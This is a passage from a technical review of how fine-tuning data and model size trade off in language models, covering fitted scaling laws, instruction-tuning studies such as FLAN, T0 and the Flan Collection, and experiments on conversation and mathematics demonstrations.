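L = A/X^α + B/D^β + E

Doubling the data now lowers the loss by the same amount at every size, because the term for data does not involve X. A larger model still needs fewer examples to reach a given loss, but how many fewer depends heavily on that loss. Suppose size contributes 0.5 to a small model's loss and 0.2 to a large one's, and that data contributes 0.4 at 10,000 examples and falls by a tenth with each doubling. To get within 0.8 of E, the small model needs about 100 times as many examples as the large one. To get within 0.6, it needs about 9,000 times as many. No amount of data gets the small model within 0.5. Under the multiplicative law, all sizes have the same E, so a small model can always reach a large model's loss with enough data.

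The evidence favors the multiplicative law, though not by much. Zhang and colleagues fitted both and measured how far each missed on results they had held back. Averaged over the three tuning methods, with X as model size, the errors were:

| Task | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| English–Chinese | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Summarization | 0.014 | 0.013 |

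The multiplicative law was more accurate than the additive law in six of the nine pairings of task and method. Its advantage was clearest with full tuning, where its error was less than half as large on both translation tasks and slightly smaller on summarization. For pretraining data, the two laws were nearly tied on translation, and the additive law was more accurate on summarization. Zhang and colleagues described the laws as performing similarly. They had no theoretical reason to prefer the multiplicative law but adopted it because its average error was slightly lower.

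The same question is unsettled for pretraining, even though researchers have far more runs to work with. The widely used "Chinchilla" law is additive, with separate terms for model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) reports that this law predicts the loss poorly at the edges of the tested range of sizes and data because it leaves out their interaction, and proposes one more exponent to link them. Exchange rates depend on the fit at these edges because they compare a small model trained on a lot of data with a large one trained on little.

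Under either law, if all model sizes share the same exponents, a larger model cannot gain more than a smaller one from a doubling of the tuning data. If larger models do gain more on some tasks, as the capacity account predicts, the difference would appear only as a pattern in the errors of the fit, or as a higher β for larger models when each size is fitted separately.

### A head start from pretraining

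These formulas treat tuning data as if a model started from nothing. With D near zero, a pure power law gives an enormous loss, but a pretrained model is already fairly good at many tasks before it sees a single example. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, added a term for this head start:

L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D_l, the "pre-learned data size," represents the tuning data that pretraining has in effect already supplied. Because it is added to D^β, it is not a number of examples. When D^β is much smaller than D_l, more data hardly changes their sum, so the loss falls slowly. When D^β is much larger, the curve behaves like an ordinary power law. Doubling the data reduces the loss most where D^β equals D_l.

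Lin and colleagues tuned 30 models, from about 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on English–Chinese translation, news headline writing, and a collection of instructions called FLAN. They tuned each model on 14 dataset sizes, from 200 examples to about 1.6 million. On log-log axes, most of the curves bent downward at first and then straightened. The older type of law cannot fit that bend, and its typical error was 0.036, compared with 0.007 for the new law with the same number of fitted constants. Hernandez and colleagues would have missed this early part of the curve because their smallest datasets were already well past it.

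Every model has its own B, D_l, β and E, so the law contains no term for model size and gives no exchange rate. Lin and colleagues left that for future work. If a larger base model differed only in having a larger D_l, its advantage would be a fixed addition to D^β. That addition would matter a lot with 200 examples and very little with a million, so the exchange rate would fall toward 1 as the data grew, as it would with the better prior in the Bayesian calculation.

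Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked at how far pretraining can go in replacing tuning data. The formula, borrowed from research on images, is

L(p, f) = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of tuning data. As pretraining continues, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero but G stays. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. Even after unlimited pretraining the loss is still G · f^−β + E, and only tuning data can reduce it further. Zhang and colleagues' law has no such term, so it implies that enough pretraining would remove all the reducible loss however few examples the model was tuned on.

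Barnett fine-tuned 15 snapshots of Pythia 2.8B, an openly documented model, on very small samples of five kinds of data. The gap was largest, at 2.57, for an encyclopedia about an invented universe, whose facts could not have been in the pretraining text. For recent mathematics papers it was 0.17, with a confidence interval that reached zero. For a cat's genome it was only 0.55, which is surprising for a model trained largely on text. Barnett attributes this to most of the sequence being unpredictable, which left little to learn from it.

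On the fitted values for the encyclopedia, the pretraining term had shrunk to about 0.05, or 2% of the gap, by the last snapshot. Pretraining that model forever would reduce the tuning data it needed by only about 14%. With β at 0.12, halving the rest of the gap would take about 280 times as much tuning data. This is what one would expect if tuning has to teach new facts. The gap should be small when the behavior is already in the pretraining text.

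The study is too limited to support many conclusions about assistants. The tuning sets had between 10 and 1,100 tokens, roughly a page or two of text at most, and Barnett used only one model size because adding size as a third variable would have cost too much. Barnett speculates that larger models have smaller gaps, which would be worth testing because the savings could continue if the gap shrank steadily. If the gap were the same at every size, the exchange rate would approach 1 as models grew, and very large models would bring no further savings.

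### Laws for instruction data

Zhang and colleagues call translation and summarization closed tasks, meaning that the input largely determines a good output. Most requests to an assistant can be answered well in many ways, so the loss on one reference answer is a weaker measure of quality. An assistant also has to handle many kinds of request at once and refuse some of them. None of these laws measures either ability, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether theirs would apply to creative or mixed tasks.

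The closest evidence is in Lin and colleagues' results on FLAN, a mixture of many kinds of tasks written as instructions. The results cover four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The figures are test losses, and the last column is the average over the 13 doublings from 200 examples to about 1.6 million.

| Model | 200 examples | 51,200 examples | 1,638,400 examples | Average drop per doubling |
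|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 3.203 | 2.453 | 1.663 | 0.118 |
| OPT-1.3b | 2.447 | 1.902 | 1.513 | 0.072 |
| OPT-2.7b | 2.337 | 1.873 | 1.579 | 0.058 |
| OPT-6.7b | 2.021 | 1.812 | 1.697 | 0.025 |

The 1.3-billion-parameter model did as well with 200 examples as the 350-million-parameter model did with 51,200. It used 256 times less data at about four times the size, an exchange rate of around 16. To match the smaller model's final loss of 1.663, the larger model needed about 440,000 examples (estimated by interpolation), and the exchange rate had dropped to about 2. As the target became harder, a multiplicative law would have kept the rate constant and an additive law would have made it rise, while a head start from pretraining would produce the observed fall.

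The average drop in loss per doubling of examples was smaller for each larger OPT model. It also shrank with model size in the GPT-2 family, from 0.20 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest. These results support the view that larger models need fewer examples and gain less from additional ones, though only as measured by loss.

After tuning on 1.6 million examples, the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did worse than the other three, including the one with 350 million. A fault in how the largest model was loaded or trained seems at least as likely an explanation as a real limit that lets small models overtake large ones given enough instruction data. Even before tuning, it had a higher loss on FLAN than the 350-million-parameter model, which is odd for a larger model from the same family. It also barely improved on translation, yet it was the best of the four on news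 headlines at every amount of tuning data. Repeating the run with a wider range of learning rates could settle the matter.

Across all 30 models, size was a poor predictor of performance after tuning on the whole dataset, with correlations of −0.21 on FLAN, −0.24 on headlines and 0.36 on translation. These weak correlations must come partly from comparing families that tokenize text differently, which changes the loss per token. But the models also differed in design and pretraining data, and exchange rates from one family may not apply to another.

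Even FLAN's tasks differ noticeably from what people ask of an assistant. Its answers in this experiment averaged 12 tokens, and the examples include solving a small equation, translating a sentence into Czech and saying whether two questions mean the same thing. A law fitted to such data mostly describes how well a model learns to give short, correct answers.

Newer work has added little on model size. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses effective data transferred to decide how much of each subject a tuning set should contain, but its formula puts the effect of model size into a constant, so it cannot give an exchange rate between model size and data. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), which tests ways of fitting scaling laws on a smaller budget using a collection of published results, left out the law for supervised fine-tuning because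 there was so little data for it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives a law for reinforcement learning across a wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but it covers mathematical reasoning and not demonstrations.

O'Neill and colleagues made the most recent measurements, using current models on customer tasks narrower than FLAN. With 5,000 tuning examples, loss fell steadily across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, leveling off toward a floor that differed by task. They then ran a small experiment with LoRA that varied both model size and the amount of data. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss by about 20% on a leasing task and about 8% on a security task, and these percentages were nearly the same for the 4, 8 and 14 billion parameter models.

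Equal percentages mean smaller absolute gains for the larger models, since they start from a lower loss. This favors the multiplicative law over the additive one, but weakly, because the largest model was only 3.5 times the size of the smallest. Task type mattered much more than model size. O'Neill and colleagues present the experiment as a local check, not a joint law. It can't be combined with their results on size to get an exchange rate, because one set of figures is relative to a fitted floor and the other to the total loss.

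They also raise a problem with counting examples. Their four datasets differed by a factor of about 20 in the number of answer tokens per example. Within one dataset, 10,000 examples contain about twice as many tokens as 5,000, so these runs cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more tokens. An exchange rate is a ratio, so it is the same in either unit if the examples are alike. But the number of examples needed for a task with short answers, such as FLAN, cannot be applied to a task where each demonstration is several pages long.

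## Early instruction-tuning studies that varied tasks and model size

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tuned base models on collections of standard language tasks, such as translation or judging whether a review is positive, and tested them on kinds of task left out of the tuning data. Most of these studies report test scores instead of loss, and a few varied both model size and the amount of tuning data. Scores on unseen tasks rose with model size and with the number of different tuning tasks, but extra examples of the same task often stopped helping early. One influential study found that tuning made small models worse, but later results show this is not a general rule.

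### FLAN and the harm to small models

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, using about ten templates for each. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data contained nothing from its cluster. Their main model, FLAN, has 137 billion parameters.

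"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" instruction-tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. It then tested them on three held-out clusters of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions from memory, and judging whether one sentence implies another. Tuning substantially improved the scores of the two largest models and lowered those of the three smaller ones.

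Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the 40 tasks might have used up the small models' capacity, but they did not test this. The explanation is hard to believe because the models were tuned on so little text. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the largest model's pretraining data.

Wei and colleagues also varied the number of task clusters in the tuning data from one to seven. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with no sign of leveling off, although adding sentiment analysis helped very little. Each added cluster brought new kinds of task and more examples, so this experiment could not separate their effects.

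### Task variety and the number of examples

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tasks and model size separately in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and a few worked examples. They tuned T5, a family of Google models, on up to 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 unseen ones. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

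With the 3-billion-parameter T5, the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled. Adding more examples per task stopped helping at 64. The collection averages about 3,100 examples per task, so about 98% of them were not needed to raise the score.

The Bayesian calculation described earlier suggests why. Suppose a model has already seen 64 examples of sorting reviews into positive and negative. Another such example is about equally probable whether the model has learned to follow instructions or only to sort reviews, so k is close to 1 and the example provides almost no evidence for either. An example of a new kind of task distinguishes the two possibilities much better.

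Experiments with other models and tasks mostly gave similar results. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained models to rewrite strings of symbols, which let them control the number of instructions and the number of examples separately. The models generalized to new instructions once the training instructions were varied enough, even with very few examples of each.

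Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, tuned Meta's OPT models on a collection of about 2,000 tasks. With the 30-billion-parameter model, they varied a cap that limited the weight of large datasets in the training mixture. A cap of 128 examples worked nearly as well as one of 4,096. This is weaker evidence, because the cap changes how often training draws on a task, not how many different examples are available.

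*The Right Time Matters* (2024) tracked the loss on individual unseen tasks during instruction tuning and found that most of the improvement came early. After that, the loss stayed flat on some tasks and kept falling slowly on others. This fits the selection account fairly well, though the slow later decline could reflect some learning of new skills.

### Trading model size for task variety

Wang, Mishra and colleagues also tuned T5 models of five sizes and found that the score rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of model size. T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after tuning on only 128 tasks.

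The larger model therefore matched the smaller one with 5.9 times fewer tasks. It is about four times as large, or two doublings, so each doubling of model size cut the number of tasks needed by a factor of about 2.4. At 64 examples per task, the two tuning sets would contain about 48,000 and 8,000 demonstrations. The saving depends on spreading the 8,000 across many tasks, because taking them all from a dozen would probably give a much worse model.

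Increasing the number of tasks from 128 to all 757 raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by 5.9 points to 54.3, or about 2.3 points per doubling. Wang, Mishra and colleagues varied the number of tasks only with this model, so their results don't show whether it gained more or less than the smaller T5-large. That comparison would also require T5-large's score with 128 tasks. A score of 42.1 would mean that the two models gained equally, and a higher one would mean that T5-large gained less. Separate straight lines for size and tasks can estimate how many extra tasks match a small increase in size, but they cannot show how size changes the gain per doubling of tasks.

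In *ZeroPrompt*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) varied both the training tasks and model size. They trained Chinese-language models of three sizes, mostly on tasks from their company's production systems, and tested them on unseen tasks from the same systems. The first column gives the number of examples per class, so a task with two possible labels has twice the number shown.

| Tuning data | 0.4 billion | 1.5 billion | 12 billion |
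|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 128 examples | 70.5 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| 80 tasks, 1,280 examples | 82.5 | 86.2 | 88.7 |
| 800 tasks, 128 examples | 87.3 | 89.2 | 89.4 |

Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 800 added 16.8 points for the smallest model and 4.6 for the largest. The largest model had less room to improve, but the increase also removed a smaller share of its errors (30%, compared with 57% for the smallest). The largest model scored higher at every amount of data but gained less from each increase.

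The last two rows have the same total number of examples, and the more varied set did better at every model size, by 4.8 points for the smallest model and 0.7 for the largest. Variety therefore seems to matter more when the model is small. Xu and colleagues also found that extra examples per task helped, which Wang, Mishra and colleagues did not. Ten times as many examples per task raised the smallest model's score by 12 points, even with 20 fewer tasks.

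The two studies also differ on how much model size matters. In *ZeroPrompt*, the smallest model trained on 800 tasks beat a model 30 times its size trained on 100. Doubling model size therefore helped about as much as multiplying the number of tasks by less than about 1.5, compared with 2.4 for T5. Xu and colleagues concluded that size matters less when there are very many tasks, but Wang, Mishra and colleagues pointed out that their own results contradict this. The most likely reason is that a company's production tasks resemble one another, so a small model could do well on the test by learning what they have in common. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the training and test tasks are similar. On public datasets, adding more production tasks did not steadily improve the average score.

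### Scaling to 1,800 tasks

In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) ran the widest comparison of model sizes and task counts. They tuned five T5 models, from T5-Small (about 80 million parameters) to T5-XXL (11 billion), on sets of 8 to more than 1,800 tasks. Every set included the same eight tasks, which they used to test how well the models retained what they had been taught. They tested performance on unseen tasks with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

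On MMLU, scores rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Only T5-Small peaked before reaching the full set of tasks. T5-Base, with about 250 million parameters, was still improving, and Longpre and colleagues concluded that even this model might have capacity left. That is strong evidence against the explanation offered for FLAN, where 40 tasks supposedly used up the capacity of a model more than 30 times as large. If capacity limits what models learn from such data, the limit seems to apply mainly to models smaller than any Wei and colleagues tested.

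Performance on the eight trained tasks instead peaked at around 200 training tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. The decline could come from limited capacity or from dilution, since each of the eight tasks makes up a smaller share of the mixture as others are added. In Iyer and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model, scores on trained tasks stayed flat as the number of training tasks grew from 16 to 1,024, while scores on unseen tasks rose.

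Logarithmic growth also means each new task adds less than the one before. If the trend is exact, going from 8 tasks to 16 helps as much as going from 900 to 1,800. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the gain eventually becomes negligible, perhaps because a limited number of representative tasks cover most of what the model needs.

Tasks also differ in value. When Longpre and colleagues removed Super-NaturalInstructions, the largest source by number of tasks, from an evenly weighted mixture, the tuned model's MMLU score fell by only 0.5 points. Removing the much smaller original FLAN collection lowered the score by 1.6 points. An exchange rate between number of tasks and model size therefore holds only for the collection used to measure it.

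Google also tuned PaLM, its largest language model at the time, on 1,836 tasks to make Flan-PaLM. Iyer and colleagues list its scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard next to those of OPT models they tuned on their full collection. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, many of which require reasoning. The prompts included five worked examples for MMLU and three for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard, before and after tuning | MMLU, before and after tuning |
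|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3 billion | 27.9 → 26.5 | 25.9 → 29.5 |
| OPT 30 billion | 28.4 → 30.9 | 26.1 → 43.2 |
| OPT 175 billion | 30.2 → 35.7 | 34.2 → 47.1 |
| PaLM 62 billion | 37.4 → 47.5 | 55.1 → 59.6 |
| PaLM 540 billion | 49.1 → 57.9 | 71.3 → 73.5 |

The smallest OPT model gained the least from tuning, but the smaller PaLM model gained more than the larger one. Their starting scores partly explain this difference. Before tuning, the two smaller OPT models scored little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing, while the larger PaLM model already answered most questions correctly. On BIG-Bench Hard, tuning removed about the same share of errors at both PaLM sizes, 16% and 17%.

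On MMLU, instruction tuning made up for a smaller model in the OPT family but not in the PaLM family. The tuned 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 9 points higher than the untuned 175-billion-parameter version, but the tuned 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 12 points lower than the untuned 540-billion-parameter version. OPT was pretrained on far fewer tokens, 180 billion compared with roughly 800 billion for PaLM. Like the gaps that Munjal and colleagues measured, these figures don't show how much tuning is equivalent to a given increase in model size.

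### Why later small models benefited

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reported the first contrary result within weeks of FLAN, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on a similar mixture and called the result T0. It improved on every unseen dataset in their main test, and a 3-billion-parameter version also improved. They suggested that the type of model and the variety of the prompts might explain the disagreement with Wei and colleagues.

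FLAN's models are decoder-only, like most current language models, and learned by predicting the next word. T5 has a separate encoder for reading the input and learned mainly by filling in missing stretches of text. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, pretrained models with several combinations of architecture and training method on the same text, then tuned them all on T0's data. Tuning raised the score of a decoder-only model with 4.8 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word, from 42.4 to 51.4 on T0's unseen tasks. The T5-like combination reached 60.6. The type of model therefore affects how well tuning works, but small decoder-only models can also benefit. Tuning raised the smallest OPT model's MMLU score from 23.5 to 34.9 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

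Prompt variety does not explain the disagreement either. Sanh and colleagues tuned versions of the 11-billion-parameter model with different numbers of prompts per dataset. One prompt per dataset improved performance substantially, and more prompts improved it further.

A better mixture of data is another possibility, which Longpre and colleagues' results partly test. They tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the original FLAN data, and it scored 41.4 on MMLU without worked examples. That is well above chance and above the 25.9 that Iyer and colleagues list for an untuned 11-billion-parameter T5 given five worked examples. Tuned on the 2022 collection instead, the same model scored 50.3. The newer data was clearly better, but a small T5 still benefited from the old data.

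The prompts given to the untuned model may matter more. In their main comparison, Wei and colleagues gave the tuned model instructions, but because the untuned model handled instructions poorly, they gave it prompts written for GPT-3, which present a task as text to continue. Sanh and colleagues gave the tuned and untuned models the same prompts, which puts the untuned model at a disadvantage.

In Iyer and colleagues' results, the measured benefit of tuning depended heavily on the prompts. On a set of easy science questions, the untuned 30-billion-parameter OPT got 63.9% right with prompts adapted from GPT-3's and 34.2% with FLAN's instructions. After tuning, it got 64.9% and 72.5%, gains of 1 and 38 points. If Wei and colleagues used GPT-3's prompts for their small untuned models too, some of the apparent harm from tuning may come from testing the untuned models in the format that suited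 them best and the tuned models in a harder one.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Roberts and colleagues also tested their decoder-only model on prompts tailored to GPT-3, and tuning still improved its score from 44.2 to 50.4. Three of the roughly 30 datasets in that test were also in the tuning data, which may have inflated the gain. They tuned on 13 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as Wei and colleagues, and used a much higher learning rate. They also found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made a large difference to performance on unseen tasks.

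None of these studies retrained FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model with one factor changed at a time, so the cause remains uncertain. The different prompts and much shorter training seem likelier explanations than a lack of capacity. Very small models may still be an exception. *CLASS-IT* (2025) instruction-tuned small models pretrained on roughly as much text as a child encounters. The tuning helped somewhat when followed by further training on a specific task, but had no clear benefit otherwise. Those models were both small and briefly pretrained, so the result does not show which factor was responsible.

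### Short answers and open-ended conversation

For many of their tests, the T0 and OPT researchers computed the probability of each possible answer and counted the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of having the model write an answer. This measures whether a model can pick out the correct answer, but a conversation also requires choosing what to include, how much to write and when to ask a question.

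Wang, Mishra and colleagues had their models write answers, but they acknowledge that their tasks lean toward short ones. Such tasks also make it easy to score points on ROUGE-L. Copying the answer from a randomly chosen worked example scored 28.5, almost as much as the 30.2 of an untuned 11-billion-parameter T5. Similarity to a single reference reply would be an even weaker measure of quality in conversation.

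The same problem affects comparisons between assistants. The tuned 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 62.0 on this test and the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 52.1, but the test does not measure the human preferences that InstructGPT was tuned to satisfy.

When Iyer and colleagues made dialogue just 0.5% of the tuning data, the 30-billion-parameter model's average score without worked examples fell from 46.0 to 44.8, mainly because it became worse at giving answers in the required format. They left dialogue out of the final models' tuning data. Data that makes a model more conversational can therefore lower its score on these benchmarks, and a reduction in the number of examples needed, as measured on them, may not carry over to conversational demonstrations.

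People also phrase requests in ways that no collection of templates covers. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) tested tuned models on valid instructions worded in ways that did not appear in the tuning data. Accuracy fell by more than five points on average, and larger versions of Flan-T5 did not reliably avoid the loss. A larger model may therefore need fewer tasks to reach a given benchmark score but still need as much variety in how requests are phrased.

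## Experiments that vary demonstrations and model size together

When researchers tune several sizes of base model on the same demonstrations, the larger models nearly always do better. Whether extra demonstrations can make up for a smaller model depends on the ability. In conversation, most of the improvement comes from the first thousand or so demonstrations, and small models then level off below large ones. In mathematics, small models keep improving for longer and close part of the gap. On one test of logic, doubling the data helped about as much as doubling the parameters. These experiments are the most direct evidence on supervised fine-tuning, but the largest of them used Meta's LLaMA models from 2023, which are weak by current standards.

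### Conversation

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) report the fullest set of curves in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. They tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on ShareGPT, a collection of about 86,000 exchanges between people and chatbots such as ChatGPT, and on fractions of it as small as 1/256. GPT-4 then graded the models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Each score is an average of three runs.

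| Demonstrations | 7 billion | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | 4.00 | 2.95 | 2.30 |
| 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.24 | 5.99 |
| 5,378 | 5.61 | 5.66 | 6.17 |
| 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.03 | 6.66 |
| 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.13 | 6.63 |

Going from 336 demonstrations to 1,344 adds 1.1 points for the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 3.7 for the largest (33 billion). Going from 1,344 to 86,060, about 64 times as many, adds only 0.6 to 0.9 points. Over that range, the gain per doubling is 0.13 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.15 for the 13-billion one and 0.11 for the 33-billion one, so there is no clear trend with size. But the largest model scores higher with 1,344 demonstrations than the smallest does with all 86,060.

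With only 336 demonstrations, the smallest model scores highest. The training recipe seems a likelier explanation than a real advantage for small models. Every model trained for three passes over its data at the same learning rate. The paper gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 128 in another, so three passes over 336 demonstrations took either about 60 updates or only 8. That may have been too few to stop the larger models from behaving like base models. When the researchers combined the 336 chat demonstrations with 508 on mathematics and code, scores again rose with model size, from 4.1 to 4.4 to 4.6. The extra updates could explain this, although the added variety may have helped too.

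LIMA is the best-known evidence that a strong base model needs only 1,000 demonstrations. It compared a 65-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 but tested larger datasets on a 7-billion-parameter model, so these results don't show whether the larger model would have gained from more data. The smaller model's scores stayed flat when its data increased 16-fold, whereas in the table the same increase raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.11 to 5.85. The two studies used different data and graders, and either could explain the difference.

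Gains from additional demonstrations also seem to level off early in newer base models. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten datasets. For three of the models, they compared 1,000 demonstrations with 20,000 and found that the larger sets did not consistently improve accuracy. That result covers many pairings of dataset and benchmark, so it could hide real gains on some of them.

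Harada and colleagues also found that 1,000 demonstrations from LIMA gave no substantial gains over 1,000 from Alpaca or UltraChat, two datasets written largely by language models. This makes LIMA's large base model a more likely reason for its success than its carefully chosen examples. But all the models in this comparison were small, and careful selection might matter more at 65 billion parameters.

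The most recent of these experiments is small. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tuned each of three Qwen models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 demonstrations. They scored the models by their win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

| Demonstrations | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
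|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 6.57 | 11.68 |
| 20,000 | 3.08 | 7.75 | 13.38 |
| 50,000 | 4.35 | 8.02 | 13.77 |

The largest model gained the most points (2.1, compared with 1.6 for the smallest), but the smallest improved its score by 60% and the largest by only 18%. The two larger models made most of their progress by 20,000 demonstrations, while the smallest made most of its progress after that. This is weak evidence that larger models level off sooner, because the test has 805 questions, so chance alone can move a score by about a point, and because the 3-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation than the other two.

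### Mathematics

In mathematics, additional demonstrations keep helping for much longer. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to 70 billion parameters in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They tuned seven models from the LLaMA and LLaMA 2 families on fractions of GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with 7,473 worked solutions for training.

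The researchers then expanded the data without adding new problems. Each tuned model generated 100 solutions to every training problem, and they kept the correct ones that used different calculations. Combining the solutions from five models gave a set of about 110,000.

The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved. In the "prompt only" column, the untuned model had eight worked examples in its prompt. For the smaller amounts of data, Yuan and colleagues tried two training lengths, and the table shows the better result.

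| Base model | Prompt only | 234 | 934 | 7,473 | 110,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 11.0 | 9.5 | 17.9 | 35.9 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 19.5 | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA 33B | 35.6 | 25.3 | 39.3 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA 65B | 50.9 | 28.9 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14.6 | 14.2 | 21.8 | 41.6 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 28.7 | 17.1 | 33.4 | 50.0 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 56.8 | 27.4 | 57.8 | 63.2 | 64.8 |

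The LLaMA 2 models give a cleaner comparison of sizes because the paper's compute figures imply that Meta pretrained all three on about the same amount of data, 2 trillion tokens. In the first LLaMA family, Meta trained the two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion.

Between 934 and 7,473 demonstrations, the LLaMA 2 models gained 6.6, 5.5 and 1.8 points per doubling of the data, from smallest to largest. For the original LLaMA models, the gain rose from 6.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 7.8 at 13 billion, then fell to 5.1 at 33 billion and 4.4 at 65 billion. Yuan and colleagues conclude that better base models benefit less from more data. This holds from LLaMA 13B upward but not among the three weakest models. Under Hernandez and colleagues' combined formula, the gain can rise with size and then fall.

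Much of the difference disappears when the gains are measured as a share of remaining errors. Over the same three doublings, six of the seven models removed between 22% and 29% of their errors, and LLaMA 2 70B removed 13%. Dong and colleagues tested mathematics over a wider range, from 430 demonstrations to 110,142. Their 7-billion-parameter model gained 36 points and their 33-billion-parameter model gained 29, but all three of their models removed 40% to 42% of their errors. The two papers are not independent, as they share several researchers and report identical scores at two points on the curve, which suggests that they share some runs.

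The larger model also made more of its gains early, with less data. In Dong and colleagues' results, the 33-billion-parameter model gained 25 points between 430 and 6,883 demonstrations, slightly more than the 23 points the 7-billion-parameter model gained. The next 16-fold increase in demonstrations added 3 points for the larger model and 13 for the smaller one. Larger models would therefore appear to gain more from extra data in a study that covered only the first part of this range, and less in a study that covered only the second.

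Part of the late flattening probably comes from the data. Increasing the set from 7,473 solutions to 110,000 raised LLaMA 7B's score by 13.2 points and LLaMA 65B's by only 0.4. But LLaMA models with at most 33 billion parameters generated the extra solutions, which covered no new problems. A 65-billion-parameter model may gain little from smaller models' solutions to problems it has already trained on. Human-written solutions to new problems might have helped it more.

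The number of demonstrations can also be a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them. Yuan and colleagues compared about 400,000 machine-written solutions, including near-duplicates, with about 47,000 that used different calculations. The smaller set gave better results for three of the four models they tested. Wu and colleagues chose demonstrations that covered many topics and seemed likely to teach the model the most. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned on 20,000 of these solved 62% of problems on a harder mathematics test, compared with 59% after tuning on 100,000 chosen at random. The number of examples needed can therefore be compared across model sizes only when every model trains on the same kind of data.

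Tuning on all 7,473 solutions improved on prompting by 24.9 points for LLaMA 7B, 25.2 for 13B, 19.0 for 33B and 8.4 for 65B. In the LLaMA 2 family, the gain fell from 27.0 points to 21.3 and then 6.4 as model size increased. Larger models also tended to need more demonstrations before tuning beat prompting. The smallest tested amount at which it did was 467 demonstrations for LLaMA 7B, 934 for 33B and 3,737 for 65B.

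A larger model can need more demonstrations to make tuning worthwhile, but fewer to reach a given score. LLaMA 65B solved 39.5% of the problems after tuning on 467 demonstrations, more than LLaMA 7B did after tuning on 7,473. With eight examples in its prompt and no tuning, the 65-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 13-billion-parameter model tuned on 110,000 demonstrations.

Results with very little data depend heavily on how long the model trains. LLaMA 13B solved none of the test problems after three passes over 234 demonstrations, but 8.6% after 96 passes. LLaMA 2 70B also did better with 96 passes over 234 demonstrations. With 467 demonstrations, however, it solved 52.8% after three passes and only 33.6% after 48. No single number of passes suited every model size and amount of data. This is another reason to distrust the reversed order on MT-Bench at 336 demonstrations,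 where every model trained for three passes.

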